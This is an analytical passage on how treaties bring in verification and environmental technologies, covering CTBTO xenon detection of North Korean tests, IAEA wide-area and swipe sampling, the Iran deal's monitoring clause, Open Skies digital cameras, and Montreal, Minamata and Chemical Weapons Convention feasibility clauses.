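
When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, only ten of the planned forty stations had xenon equipment, all of it on trial, and none was near North Korea. CTBTO's model of winds and weather predicted that the gas would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, and the station there detected radioactive xenon two weeks after the explosion. By then only about 16 per cent of the original xenon-133 would have been left. CTBTO says this success sped up the installation of the other stations, and by August 2010 there were 26.

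The network found no xenon from the 2009 test. It detected none from the February 2013 test for 55 days, until a station at Takasaki in Japan picked up xenon-131m and xenon-133 in proportions that fitted an explosion more than 50 days earlier. After that long, these are the only two of the four isotopes that would still be present in useful amounts (see table). For the three tests in 2016 and 2017, analysts found no xenon that they could firmly attribute to the explosions.

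Seismic stations recorded all six tests. Xenon can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but its absence does not rule out a nuclear test, because the gas may stay underground or come out so late that little of it is left.

### A requirement that is not yet law

On 30 June 2025, 32 of the 40 gas systems were in place and 26 were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the same totals for the end of the year, although the organization installed five next-generation systems during 2025. Most presumably replaced older machines.

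The number of noble gas systems rose by only one in the eleven years after October 2014, from 31 to 32. Seven of the 80 radionuclide stations have not been built, which may explain part of the gap. The gas systems are also less dependable, delivering 87 per cent of the expected data in 2024 compared with 96 per cent for the particle detectors. Only five of the network's 16 laboratories are certified for noble gas analysis, compared with 14 for particle analysis.

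The Preparatory Commission has installed all of this equipment although the treaty is not in force. The network must be ready whenever the treaty takes effect, so the Commission has gone ahead with the forty detectors. It has staff and a regular budget, which CTBTO put at about \$139 million for 2025, and since 1997 it has spent roughly \$560 million on installing and upgrading stations of all kinds.

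Gas detectors at the other forty stations depend on the plan that paragraph 10 calls for. Only the Conference can adopt that plan, and it cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

### Wide-area sampling and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear plants leak traces of the materials they process, however well they are sealed. In the early 1990s, after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the IAEA began looking for ways to find undeclared plants. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a standard text that a state can accept in addition to its basic inspection agreement.

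The Model Additional Protocol distinguishes two kinds of environmental sampling. In location-specific sampling, inspectors collect air, water, soil, vegetation or smears at and immediately around a particular place. In wide-area sampling, which Article 9 covers, they collect these samples at a set of locations to draw conclusions about a whole region. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, gives the article's text and history.

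Under Article 9, a state "shall provide" access to the locations that the Agency specifies for wide-area sampling. If it cannot, it must make "every reasonable effort" to meet the Agency's needs at other locations. The Agency may not ask for access until its Board of Governors has approved the use of the technique and the procedures for it, and the Agency has consulted the state.

The IAEA Secretariat first proposed sampling "over wide areas" in a draft of 27 February 1996. Its early drafts allowed sampling anywhere in a state, without a stated purpose. At the Board's March meeting, Mexico called the proposal excessive and said the Agency should use the method only when there was full confidence in it and it would save the states concerned money. In June, China wanted it left out altogether because it was unproven and raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. European governments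 doubted it would be useful in Europe, where borders are close together, rivers cross several countries and some states have far more nuclear industry than their neighbours.

Germany broke the deadlock in January 1997 by proposing a separate article that accepted the method but suspended its use until the Board approved it. Several states supported this, at least in principle, and negotiators turned to the conditions for approval. Britain wanted proof of cost-effectiveness. Belgium, Spain and Germany wanted proof of technical feasibility as well. The United States opposed writing either condition into the text, and Germany and the chairman accepted the US position.

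Belgium then asked whether a binding text should contain provisions whose full implications nobody yet knew. The United States answered that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the Secretariat pointed out that this wording would avoid a later amendment. Belgium settled for a requirement that the Agency consult the state first. The Board adopted the Model in May 1997.

Article 9 does not require the method to be validated. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the negotiators thought feasibility and cost-effectiveness were important but did not make them formal conditions, and that the Board could reasonably be expected to consider them. They also infer from the negotiations on a related article that the Board could approve the method by reviewing it without objection, and that the individual state would not have to agree.

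The Board has 35 members and can decide most questions by a simple majority. According to the IAEA, 144 states had additional protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, and the Model is the standard text for their protocols. One Board decision could therefore make wide-area sampling available in more than a hundred countries without further ratification.

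### What wide-area sampling would cost

*Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, a 2001 review by Agency staff (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski), summarizes a feasibility study that a group of member states completed for the Agency in 1999. For a hypothetical secret plant producing 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, the study estimated how much material the plant would release and how far away samplers could detect it, in regions of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres.

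Air sampling appeared to offer the best chance of detection per sample. Analysts could narrow the search by first ruling out areas unlikely to support a secret plant, but even under the best conditions a sampling network could be expensive to run. The study also generally assumed that no known nuclear facility was operating in or near the area, which left out the situation that worried the Europeans.

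The cost depends heavily on the detection distance. If one sampler covers a circle of radius $r$, an area $A$ needs at least

$$N = \frac{A}{\pi r^2}$$

samplers, even if the circles fit together without overlapping and the wind does not matter. Take an invented country of 300,000 square kilometres. With a detection distance of 50 kilometres it needs about 38 samplers, and with one filter a day from each, laboratories would have about 14,000 samples a year to analyse. If the distance is only 10 kilometres, the country needs 955 samplers and produces about 350,000 samples a year. For comparison, the Agency collected only some 2,000 swipe samples from nuclear facilities worldwide in the first five years of that programme.

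The distance at which a plant's traces can be detected depends on how much it leaks and on the natural background. Participants in the 1999 study had to make assumptions about both, and they recommended a small field trial to check these assumptions. The Agency planned a series of trials in Britain, and possibly Russia, starting in July 2001. One was an air-sampling trial near reprocessing operations, and its results were still incomplete when Kuhn and colleagues wrote.

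Later assessments also judged the cost to be high. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory paper, refers to "exorbitant costs" for large areas. *The Case for the Application of Worldwide Marine Radioactivity Studies*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper with a 2013 report number, calls wide-area sampling the most effective deterrent against undeclared plants but "currently cost-prohibitive". It proposes studying radioactivity in the oceans as another way to find them.

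### Has the Board ever approved it?

The Board has probably not given its approval. Approval was still outstanding in 2001, and in January 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues wrote of what the Board might consider "if and when" it received a proposal. The Idaho paper's remark about cost suggests that nothing had changed a few years later. For the years since then, the evidence is mostly that no approval has been announced. Approval would have been hard to keep quiet, because it would have required the US President to notify Congress.

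Cost may not be the only reason, since the basic method was not new in 1997. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* (1994) notes that the Agency had already sampled water over wide areas in Iraq. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under special inspections ordered by the UN Security Council. The Board would be approving the method for use in ordinary member states, including those that sit on the Board.

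### American law adds another approval

Even if the Board approved the method, the Agency could not start sampling in the United States without meeting the conditions in the U.S. Code's *Environmental Sampling* provisions (sections 8151 to 8154 of Title 22), which Congress passed in December 2006. Within 30 days of a Board approval, the President must tell the relevant committees of Congress which methods the Board has approved, how well they can detect nuclear activities and whether the Agency may use them in the United States.

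The President must then make a separate determination for each proposed use on American territory and report it to Congress. Each one must find that:

- the sampling is necessary to improve the Agency's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons;
- the sampling will not give the Agency access to places, activities or information of direct national security significance;
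- the United States has had enough opportunity to consult the Agency, or has itself invited the sampling.

The necessity requirement is the hardest to meet, because air samples from Nevada would hardly ever reveal a secret plant in another country. A president might argue that a trial in the United States would help the Agency calibrate its method, or that samplers near the border could pick up traces from a neighbour. But section 8154 rules out the most natural political argument, since neither setting a good example nor building political support for sampling elsewhere counts as necessary.

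In 1997 the United States argued against putting conditions of feasibility or cost into Article 9, but nine years later Congress set stricter conditions of its own. This does not put the country in breach, because as a nuclear-weapon state it accepts inspections voluntarily and its protocol contains a national security exclusion.

States without nuclear weapons could not safely do the same. During the 1996–97 negotiations, Germany and Spain worried that access to private land would conflict with constitutional rights. Australia and others replied that a state cannot accept a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to escape it. The negotiators rejected a general exception for national constitutions and laws. Their only allowance was that a state unable to provide access must make "every reasonable effort" elsewhere, which they understood as a serious obligation.

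### Why only one clause produced equipment

The voting rules do not explain the difference, since a simple majority of the IAEA's Board is easier to obtain than two-thirds of the test-ban Conference. Neither technology was clearly more mature when the texts were written. Xenon detectors hardly existed outside laboratories in 1996, and inspectors had already tried wide-area sampling of water in Iraq.

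The treaty required a fixed number of xenon detectors by the time it entered into force, and the Preparatory Commission had the money and the mandate to provide them. Experts could therefore justify years of work on prototypes. Article 9, by contrast, forbids the Agency to act before the Board approves, but does not oblige anyone to develop the technique, propose it or put it to a vote. A Secretariat that proposed it would also have had to explain to the Board how to pay for it.

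Xenon monitoring was also much cheaper than wide-area sampling. The treaty called for only forty machines at the start, at stations that already had communications links or were due to get them, while wide-area sampling could require many more sampling points in a single large country. The Agency also had other ways of looking for secret plants, such as satellite images, open sources and location-specific sampling, whereas the test-ban network had no comparable substitute for xenon when an underground explosion released no particles.

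Of these explanations, cost is probably the most important for Article 9. A firm duty to carry out wide-area sampling would not have made hundreds of thousands of laboratory analyses affordable. For xenon, the firm duty probably mattered more, because without it there might have been little reason to turn laboratory instruments into field equipment. The other forty stations in paragraph 10 seem to support this, since xenon equipment has made no comparable progress where the treaty left its use to a later decision. But that decision would have been blocked anyway because the treaty has not entered into force.

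The negotiators wanted to keep an unproven and possibly very expensive method out of use until the Board was satisfied with it. Article 9 has done that so far, so its long disuse is not necessarily a failure. If air samplers and laboratory analysis become cheap enough, the Board can still approve the method without asking 138 states to ratify an amendment.

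## Advance acceptance of tools that a technical body approves

The IAEA's Board has apparently never approved wide-area sampling, but since 1996 the Agency's inspectors have taken much smaller samples inside nuclear plants. An inspector wipes a wall or a workbench with a clean cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for specks of uranium and plutonium. Governments did not have to sign anything new for this because their safeguards agreements, many of them from the 1970s, already let inspectors use new methods that had proved feasible.

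A state that signs such a clause accepts tools it has not seen and lets an outside body decide whether they are ready. How much control the state gives up depends on who sits on that body and whether the state can block its decisions.

### Paragraph 6 of the standard agreement

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 6, the IAEA "shall take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". It must also aim for the best cost-effectiveness and use instruments at certain strategic points to follow the flow of nuclear material "to the extent that present or future technology permits". Article 6 of Iran's agreement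 has nearly the same wording.

Paragraph 6 places a duty only on the Agency. Other paragraphs require the state to cooperate and to make sure that inspectors can do their work. Paragraph 74, which lists what inspectors may do, permits new tools by including "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". It does not say who decides whether a tool is feasible. In practice the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, have mostly decided. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States pointed out in 1996 that the Board had approved new technologies only twice under these agreements.

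Under the model, the Agency must also avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear work when it uses a new tool, protect commercial secrets and ask for only the minimum information it needs. A state that thinks a tool exceeds these limits can take the question to the Board. If that does not settle it, either side can generally go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both.

### How swipe sampling came in

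In December 1993, the Secretariat presented Programme 93+2, which turned the Agency's post-Iraq search for undeclared plants into a formal plan. The programme, named after its starting year and two-year timetable, was to work out the technical, financial and legal side of a set of new measures, including environmental sampling.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) reprints the Secretariat's case to the Board. It lists twelve field trials in eleven countries, from Sweden in September 1993 to a second Japanese trial planned for March 1995. Nine were complete by the end of January 1995. They covered reactors, research centres, enrichment plants and a reprocessing plant. Samples taken in or near a building gave very specific evidence of current activity inside and, in some cases, of past activity.

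The Secretariat offered two legal grounds for making sampling routine. One was that sampling counted as surveillance, which paragraph 74 allows. This seems a stretch, since most people would take surveillance to mean cameras. The stronger ground was that paragraph 74 also allows other objective methods if they have been shown to be feasible, a reading that paragraph 6 supports. The field trials had shown that sampling was feasible, so inspectors could take samples wherever they already had a right to inspect.

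The Secretariat admitted that a stricter reading was possible, under which the Agency has only the powers that an agreement spells out. It also noted that the Board had the final say on interpretation for the Agency. In June 1995 the Board "took note" of the plan and urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the Secretariat would work out the arrangements with each of them. Taking note is weaker than approving, which probably helped, because no government had to vote for a broad reading of its own agreement.

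The argument covered only places that inspectors could already enter, which on routine inspections were limited to the strategic points. The Secretariat therefore split its proposals in two. It would carry out the first part, including sampling at those places, under existing authority. The second part, which included sampling anywhere else, needed new consent and became the Additional Protocol.

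About 100 inspectors were due to complete a course in collecting samples by the end of September 1996, according to the IAEA's 1996 report. A new clean laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria was due to be fully running that month. Inspectors started with enrichment plants and with hot cells, the shielded chambers where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. They first took baseline samples of what a plant's normal work left behind, so that later samples would show anything new. By June 1997 they had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells in 26 states, according to the IAEA's 1997 report.

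The Secretariat estimated that 1,000 samples a year would cost about \$5.2 million. Examining 20 single particles from one sample cost around \$10,000, while a cheap analysis of a whole sample cost \$400.

The Agency still introduces tools in this way. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that in the twelve months to June 2025 the Agency authorized a partly autonomous robot for checking spent fuel under water, and deep-learning software for reviewing surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities. Inspectors already did both tasks, so these tools raise fewer legal questions than swipes did.

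### "Other objective measures" in the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places, including some with no nuclear material. Article 6 lists what they may do there, such as look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. It also allows "other objective measures" that are technically feasible, once the Agency has consulted the state and the Board has agreed to their use.

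The Secretariat's first draft referred to paragraph 74. Many states objected that the wording was vague and would expose them to untested methods, this time at non-nuclear sites. After the July 1996 meetings, Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain proposed that each new measure require the agreement of the state concerned. Germany proposed that the Board approve new measures instead. The United States wanted to keep the Secretariat's wording.

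Rosenthal and colleagues describe the argument that followed in October:

- Slovakia worried that new equipment might harm public health, the environment or property.
- Algeria, Egypt and Iran said that states had to become familiar with a technique before they could trust its results.
- Syria and Brazil thought that their own laws might forbid some novel technologies.
- The Secretariat answered that Board approval would be far more uniform than separate deals with each state, and Germany agreed that measures should not apply in some countries and not in others.
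- Greece said that approvals would tie the Board up in technical detail, and New Zealand feared delay. Both also opposed giving each state a say.

The chairman's next draft contained two versions, one with review by the Board and consultation with the state, the other with the state's agreement. In January 1997 Germany suggested "agreed by the Board", explaining that this meant "reviewed without objection". Nobody disputed that the Board would clear a measure once, for general use, rather than for each inspection. Belgium, which was not always on the Board, had consultation with the state restored.

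At places the state has not declared, inspectors must start with environmental samples. If the samples do not settle the question, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors, but any other measure needs the state's consent, though not a decision by the Board. The states that had asked for mutual agreement therefore got it for the places where an inspection was likely to be most sensitive.

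Under the German explanation, a measure passes without a formal decision if no governor objects, but it is unclear what happens if one does. The Board might then vote under its usual rules, or the measure might fail, which would give each of the 35 governors a veto. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude only that no formal decision is necessary.

It is hard to tell how often the Agency has used this clause, because silence can count as approval. Its most important new tool, environmental sampling, did not need the clause because Article 6 already names it. Inspectors used the Protocol's access rights to take samples at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places that Iran had not declared, and the Agency has reported that the samples contained man-made uranium particles.

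### The technology clause in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Among other things, it promised for 15 years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons.

Section N of the Iran nuclear deal's *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments* covers monitoring equipment. For "15 years or longer", Iran would permit online enrichment measurement, electronic seals that report their status to inspectors, and "other IAEA approved and certified modern technologies". The last category leaves tools to be chosen later by the IAEA alone, and Iran kept no veto over them. Section N also gives no role to the joint commission of the deal's members, which settled other matters, such as disputes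 over access to undeclared sites.

Iran had some protection. New tools had to be "in line with internationally accepted IAEA practice", so the Agency could not easily invent a device for Iran alone. The instruments would send their readings to an Agency workspace at each nuclear site, and the text does not mention sending them to Vienna. The purpose was to make monitoring of this deal more efficient.

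The named tool was newer than that wording suggests. According to the IAEA, the Agency already had plans for an online enrichment monitor when the deal was struck, and sped up the work because of the deal. The monitor was first used in Iran, in January 2016, and the Agency planned to introduce it later at enrichment plants elsewhere. A detector on a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235 in the gas passing through, while sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature. The device uses these measurements to calculate the enrichment level continuously. Inspectors still took some samples for laboratory analysis, which is slower but more precise.

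The monitor does not seem to have failed technically. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal's extra monitoring measures, including those in Section N. The Agency's equipment kept recording for a while, but Iran held on to the data. In June 2022 the Agency removed the enrichment monitor and more than two dozen cameras at Iran's demand. Iran had honoured the clause for about five of the promised fifteen years.

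Ordinary inspections under Iran's safeguards agreement continued for longer. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran still let inspectors into undamaged facilities, according to the Director General's March 2026 statement to the Board (IAEA (2026)). In his June statement, he reported that all inspection work in Iran had ended in February 2026 (IAEA (2026)).

### From film to digital cameras under Open Skies

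The Treaty on Open Skies, which 34 states eventually joined, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's whole territory and take pictures. It opened for signature in 1992 and took effect in 2002. Article IV allows four kinds of sensor and limits the resolution of each to 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras and for video, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. The sensors must be commercially available to all members.

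The Open Skies Treaty leaves decisions on new kinds of sensor, and on improvements to existing ones, to its Consultative Commission in Vienna, on which every member sits. Under Article X, such changes do not count as amendments, so no parliament has to ratify them. But the Commission decides by consensus, defined as the absence of any objection. Members have therefore agreed in advance to a quick procedure, but not to the tools approved through it. If each of the 34 members had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would have about a 71 per cent chance of passing, compared with 17 per cent for the 178 parties in the test-ban example.

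The Commission does not appear to have added a fifth kind of sensor. Around 2010, as manufacturers phased out film, it worked out rules for the digital cameras that would replace it, including how to measure their resolution and what format members should use to exchange images.

The limit on detail made this easier, because it applies to the picture and not to the machine. The smallest detail that a camera shows grows in proportion to the aircraft's height. If a test from height $H$ shows details of $r$ centimetres, the lowest permitted height is roughly

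$$H_{\min} = H \times \frac{30}{r}$$

A camera that shows details of 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres may not be used below 3,000 metres, and a sharper camera must be flown higher. The actual procedure uses test flights over a striped target on the ground and makes further corrections.

Members also check the equipment themselves. Before an aircraft enters service, any member may send experts to examine it and its sensors and to analyse pictures from test flights. Before each mission, the country to be observed may inspect the aircraft again. That country's representatives fly on board, and it receives a copy of the images. It can also require the observing country to use an aircraft it provides.

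Some Americans still thought digital cameras gave Russia too much. In 2014 members of Congress pressed the Obama administration to refuse approval for digital cameras on an older Russian aircraft, but the administration eventually approved them. In 2016 Admiral Cecil Haney, who headed US Strategic Command, warned Congress about what Russia could learn from such flights. Digital images distinguish more shades of grey than film, and analysts can process them quickly. The 30-centimetre limit restricts neither advantage. Defenders of the treaty replied that by then anyone could buy satellite pictures nearly as sharp.

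The dispute peaked in September 2018, at an examination near Moscow by experts from more than twenty countries. Russia presented the Tu-214ON, a new aircraft with digital cameras, and the American delegation refused to sign the certification document. Russia said the delegation gave no technical reason. Congress had recently put new conditions on American participation in the treaty, and officials in Washington were divided about staying in it. The United States signed about a week later, and the aircraft flew over the country the following spring.

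The episode can be used to argue for or against advance acceptance. The technical check worked, since no expert is known to have found a fault in the aircraft, and that probably made the refusal hard to defend. But one government could still delay a sensor that the Commission's rules already allowed. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, chiefly citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia left in December 2021.

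### Why states accepted tools in advance

Trust in the approving body mattered most at the IAEA. Austria, Greece and Sweden told the other negotiators that there was no reason to mistrust the Secretariat. States with less confidence in it had other protections. The laboratories did not know where their samples came from. By 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, in countries that included Brazil, China, Russia and the United States, so a state could hardly claim that its rivals controlled every result. Open Skies members made up the approving body themselves, so they did not need to trust an outside one.

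A narrow purpose helped in every case, though in different ways. In the standard safeguards agreement, a new tool changes what inspectors can detect but not where they can go. Open Skies sets a numerical limit on the detail any camera may reveal. A similar limit would suit Brenn, which worries about what a better gate scanner would reveal about its radars. If the treaty with Aldova said that the scanner may display only one coloured light, Brenn could accept a new model with less worry, provided its engineers could confirm that the device did nothing more.

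Inspection of the equipment is the hardest of the three to arrange. The Open Skies Treaty went furthest in allowing it. At the IAEA, the state gets a share of each sample, and another is kept in reserve in case of contamination or disagreement. Algeria proposed this in 1997 and learned that it was already the practice. Brazil had asked for a representative to follow the analysis of its samples, but the Secretariat doubted that this was feasible, and nobody pursued the idea. When cameras and seals send data by satellite, the Agency must know that the data are genuine, and the state wants nobody else to read them. The 1996 trials in Switzerland, the United States and South Africa authenticated the data for the Agency and encrypted them for the state.

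These arrangements do not fully explain why states accepted new verification measures. In their companion volume on 1991–96, Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the success of the Additional Protocol largely to American leadership, the shock of Iraq and the willingness of the nuclear-weapon states to accept some of its measures themselves. Iran wanted sanctions lifted, and after more than a decade of dispute with the Agency, it is unlikely to have accepted Section N out of trust.

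### Is it a blank cheque?

The main objection to these clauses is that nobody can know in advance what a tool will reveal, which is Brenn's worry about the gate scanner. Belgium objected to wide-area sampling on similar grounds and also feared that the Board might take a decision affecting Belgium while it had no seat. Parliaments similarly complain that after they ratify a text, officials in Vienna decide what it means in practice.

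Germany replied to Belgium that under the Board's rules all states could contribute to its decisions, even those without a seat. But states without a seat cannot vote, and being consulted does not give them a right to refuse. A more convincing reply is that the state already accepted the purpose of such tools when it promised to declare all its nuclear material. A swipe that exposes a secret enrichment plant takes away only the state's ability to break that promise unnoticed.

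This reply works less well for honest states. Swipes can also show what a plant did years ago, or pick up details of a process that a company regards as a trade secret. Governments that signed in the 1970s could not have known that laboratories would examine single particles. The standard agreement protects honest states with general words about confidentiality and minimum information, which leave room for argument about each new tool. Open Skies members, by contrast, can measure whether a camera breaks the 30-centimetre limit.

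The United States and others defended the phrase "objective measures" in the 1996–97 talks because it left room for future developments. Like the wide-area clause, it also meant the Agency would not have to seek amendments. Amending more than a hundred such agreements would have taken years of negotiation and led to different rules in different countries.

The objection seems strongest where the state cannot easily withdraw. Iran was able to stop applying Section N without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the 2015 deal was a political arrangement. But a safeguards agreement on the 1972 model lasts as long as the state remains in that treaty. A government that dislikes a new tool under such an agreement can complain to the Board or go to arbitration, but it cannot lawfully drop the tool and keep the rest of the agreement.

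## Duties that start when a technology is found ready, or on a fixed date

A standard safeguards agreement lets inspectors use a new method once it has proved feasible, but sets no deadline for adopting it. In other treaties, the duty to use a technology begins either when the parties formally find it ready or on a fixed date that they can postpone. Several of these clauses have been in force long enough to show what happened when the parties could not agree.

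Nearly all duties of this kind come from environmental and shipping treaties, which govern what factories may use, what countries may import and what ships may burn or install. The exception, a start date in the Chemical Weapons Convention for inspecting ordinary chemical plants, is the only one that covers how states check on one another. A factory owner who switches to a cleaner catalyst reveals no military secrets, but Brenn fears that the gate scanner would expose its radars. States will therefore probably resist a monitoring tool more than a cleaner catalyst that costs the same.

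### Goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and solvents. Article 4 restricts trade with countries outside the treaty so that they cannot profit from staying out. Paragraph 3 required the parties to draw up, within three years, a list of goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of the listed goods from those countries. For goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a CFC solvent, paragraph 4 required the parties to decide first whether banning or restricting imports was feasible.

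The original wording, reproduced by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave the parties five years from the treaty's entry into force to decide. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, and the amended text published by UNEP replaces the five-year period with its end date, 1 January 1994. If the answer was yes, the parties would list the goods in an annex, and every party that did not object to the annex would have a year to ban or restrict them.

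In UNEP's *Decision IV/27* (1992), the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, to study the question and report by 31 March 1993. In November 1993, a few weeks before the treaty's deadline for settling it, the parties decided that a ban or restriction was not feasible "at this stage". UNEP's *Decision V/17* also required the panel to review the question at regular intervals. No ban followed, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty, so there were no non-parties left to restrict.

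The parties answered by the deadline, but the clause specified no consequence if the answer was no. The practical difficulty was checking. Customs officers can find CFCs inside a refrigerator, but a finished circuit board carries hardly any trace of the solvent that cleaned it, and the parties had no right to inspect factories in countries outside the treaty. The parties did complete the list of goods containing CFCs, which became Annex D. They probably succeeded with one paragraph and failed with the other more because of what customs officers could detect than because of how the drafters structured the decision.

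### Mercury in the manufacture of vinyl chloride

Factories turn vinyl chloride into PVC plastic. Most countries make vinyl chloride from ethylene, which comes from oil and gas, without using mercury. China makes much of its supply from coal-based acetylene, using a mercury compound as the catalyst. India has one plant that uses this process.

The Minamata Convention, a 2013 treaty to reduce mercury pollution, took effect in August 2017. Its Annex B sets fixed end dates for some factory processes that use mercury, such as 2018 for making acetaldehyde and 2025 for making chlorine. Vinyl chloride production has no fixed end date. Parties must stop allowing mercury in that process five years after their Conference has established that mercury-free catalysts "based on existing processes" are technically and economically feasible. The annex does not define "feasible" or set a deadline for the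 finding.

In 2023 the Conference asked for evidence. Nine parties and three organizations sent some, and the secretariat summarized it in the Minamata Convention's *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025):

- China had tested catalysts based on gold, copper and ruthenium, and three companies had tried large-scale production. It concluded that technical feasibility was uncertain, that the catalysts were not economic and that their environmental risks were unclear.
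- Switzerland described full-scale plants using gold and copper catalysts and called them feasible and competitive.
- The United States pointed to gold catalysts in commercial use, including in China.
- The UN Industrial Development Organization, which ran a demonstration project in China from 2018 to 2025, reported some difficulties with both gold and copper. Two campaign groups cited the same project as proof that the catalysts worked.

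Brazil, Norway and the United States also pointed out that ethylene plants need no mercury. This is true but may not be relevant, because the clause refers to catalysts "based on existing processes". This phrase most naturally means that a Chinese acetylene plant must be able to change its catalyst without being rebuilt to use a different raw material. The secretariat reported that opinions differed and drew no conclusion.

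The parties took up the question in Geneva in November 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the European Union, Norway and the United States proposed that the Conference declare the alternatives feasible, which would have started the five-year period. The African Group, Britain, Switzerland, Iran and others supported them. China cited high uncertainty and, with India's support, asked for more discussion. After a week of talks, one party, which the Bulletin does not name, still rejected the evidence and wanted a report on the criteria for judging feasibility. Others replied that the Convention did not call for such a report and that it could set a dangerous precedent.

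The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025) records that the parties could not reach consensus and will reconsider the matter at their next meeting, probably in 2027, since the Conference now meets about every two years. If they find the technology ready then, the use of mercury would end in 2032. Each further meeting without consensus would delay that by about two years.

The lone party's request for criteria may have been a delaying tactic, but the drafters had left a written test out of the annex in 2013. The annex could have said, for example, that a catalyst is feasible once two plants have run on it for a year at no more than a stated extra cost. The parties would then have had facts to argue about. Agreeing on the test would also have been easier in 2013, before anyone knew which plants would pass.

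One party could block the finding because the Conference has never agreed on how it votes. In its rules of procedure, the option of voting on matters of substance is still in square brackets, which mark unagreed text, and the 2025 meeting again postponed a decision. The Convention does allow a vote on amending an annex, so if consensus failed, three quarters of those present could add an end date for vinyl chloride to Annex B. But under the opt-out rule set out in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and B* (2024), a party that cannot accept such an amendment is exempt if it says so within a year. China could therefore opt out of an end date adopted by vote. A feasibility finding would bind China, but it could not be made without China's agreement.

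#### The same clause worked for another process

Annex B has an almost identical clause for sodium or potassium methylate and ethylate, chemicals used mainly to make biodiesel. In 2023 the Conference declared that mercury-free processes for making them were feasible, an agreement listed in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023). Mercury use in their production must therefore end in November 2028.

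Both findings required consensus and neither had a written test, so the rules cannot explain why one passed and the other failed. The successful finding differed in that producers already made these chemicals without mercury on a commercial scale, the clause accepts any mercury-free process and not only a new catalyst for the old one, and no government had an industry at stake comparable to China's.

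At the 2025 meeting, the parties had more room to compromise on dates. All but two wanted to phase out dental amalgam (mercury fillings) in 2030. One wanted 2034 and another wanted no date. They settled on 2034. The finding on catalysts was a yes-or-no question with no middle ground, although the parties could have created one by agreeing that the catalysts were feasible and lengthening the five-year period.

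Fixed deadlines are also sometimes extended or missed. The same meeting extended several of the treaty's temporary exemptions for Bangladesh, India and Thailand. Mexico was not going to meet the 2025 deadline for chlorine plants, so the treaty's compliance committee recommended that it carry out its plan to stop using mercury in them by 2028. The deadline at least meant that Mexico had to explain its delay, whereas China's continued use of mercury to make vinyl chloride has not breached the treaty.

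### Chemical inspections that started unless someone stopped them

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to civilian plants to check that the plants are not making any. Inspections of plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists, called schedules, began when it took effect on 29 April 1997. The drafters postponed inspections of a much larger group of plants, which make ordinary organic chemicals that are not on any list. Some of these plants could be converted to make weapons, especially those that already work with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

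Under paragraph 22 of Part IX in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, these inspections start at the beginning of the fourth year unless the Conference decides otherwise at its regular session in the third year. The Director-General had to report for that session on experience with the first inspections. The delay gave the new organization time to learn, but the inspections could start without the parties finding it ready.

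The Conference of the States Parties of the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty, met in The Hague from 28 June to 2 July 1999. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999) shows that the Conference had a separate agenda item on the start of these inspections and had the Director-General's report.

A government that wanted to postpone could have cited many reasons. Only 34 per cent of members had reported passing the laws that the treaty requires, and 52 members had paid nothing towards the 1999 budget. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000), about a quarter of members had still not declared their plants at the end of 1999. The United States had not declared its chemical industry either.

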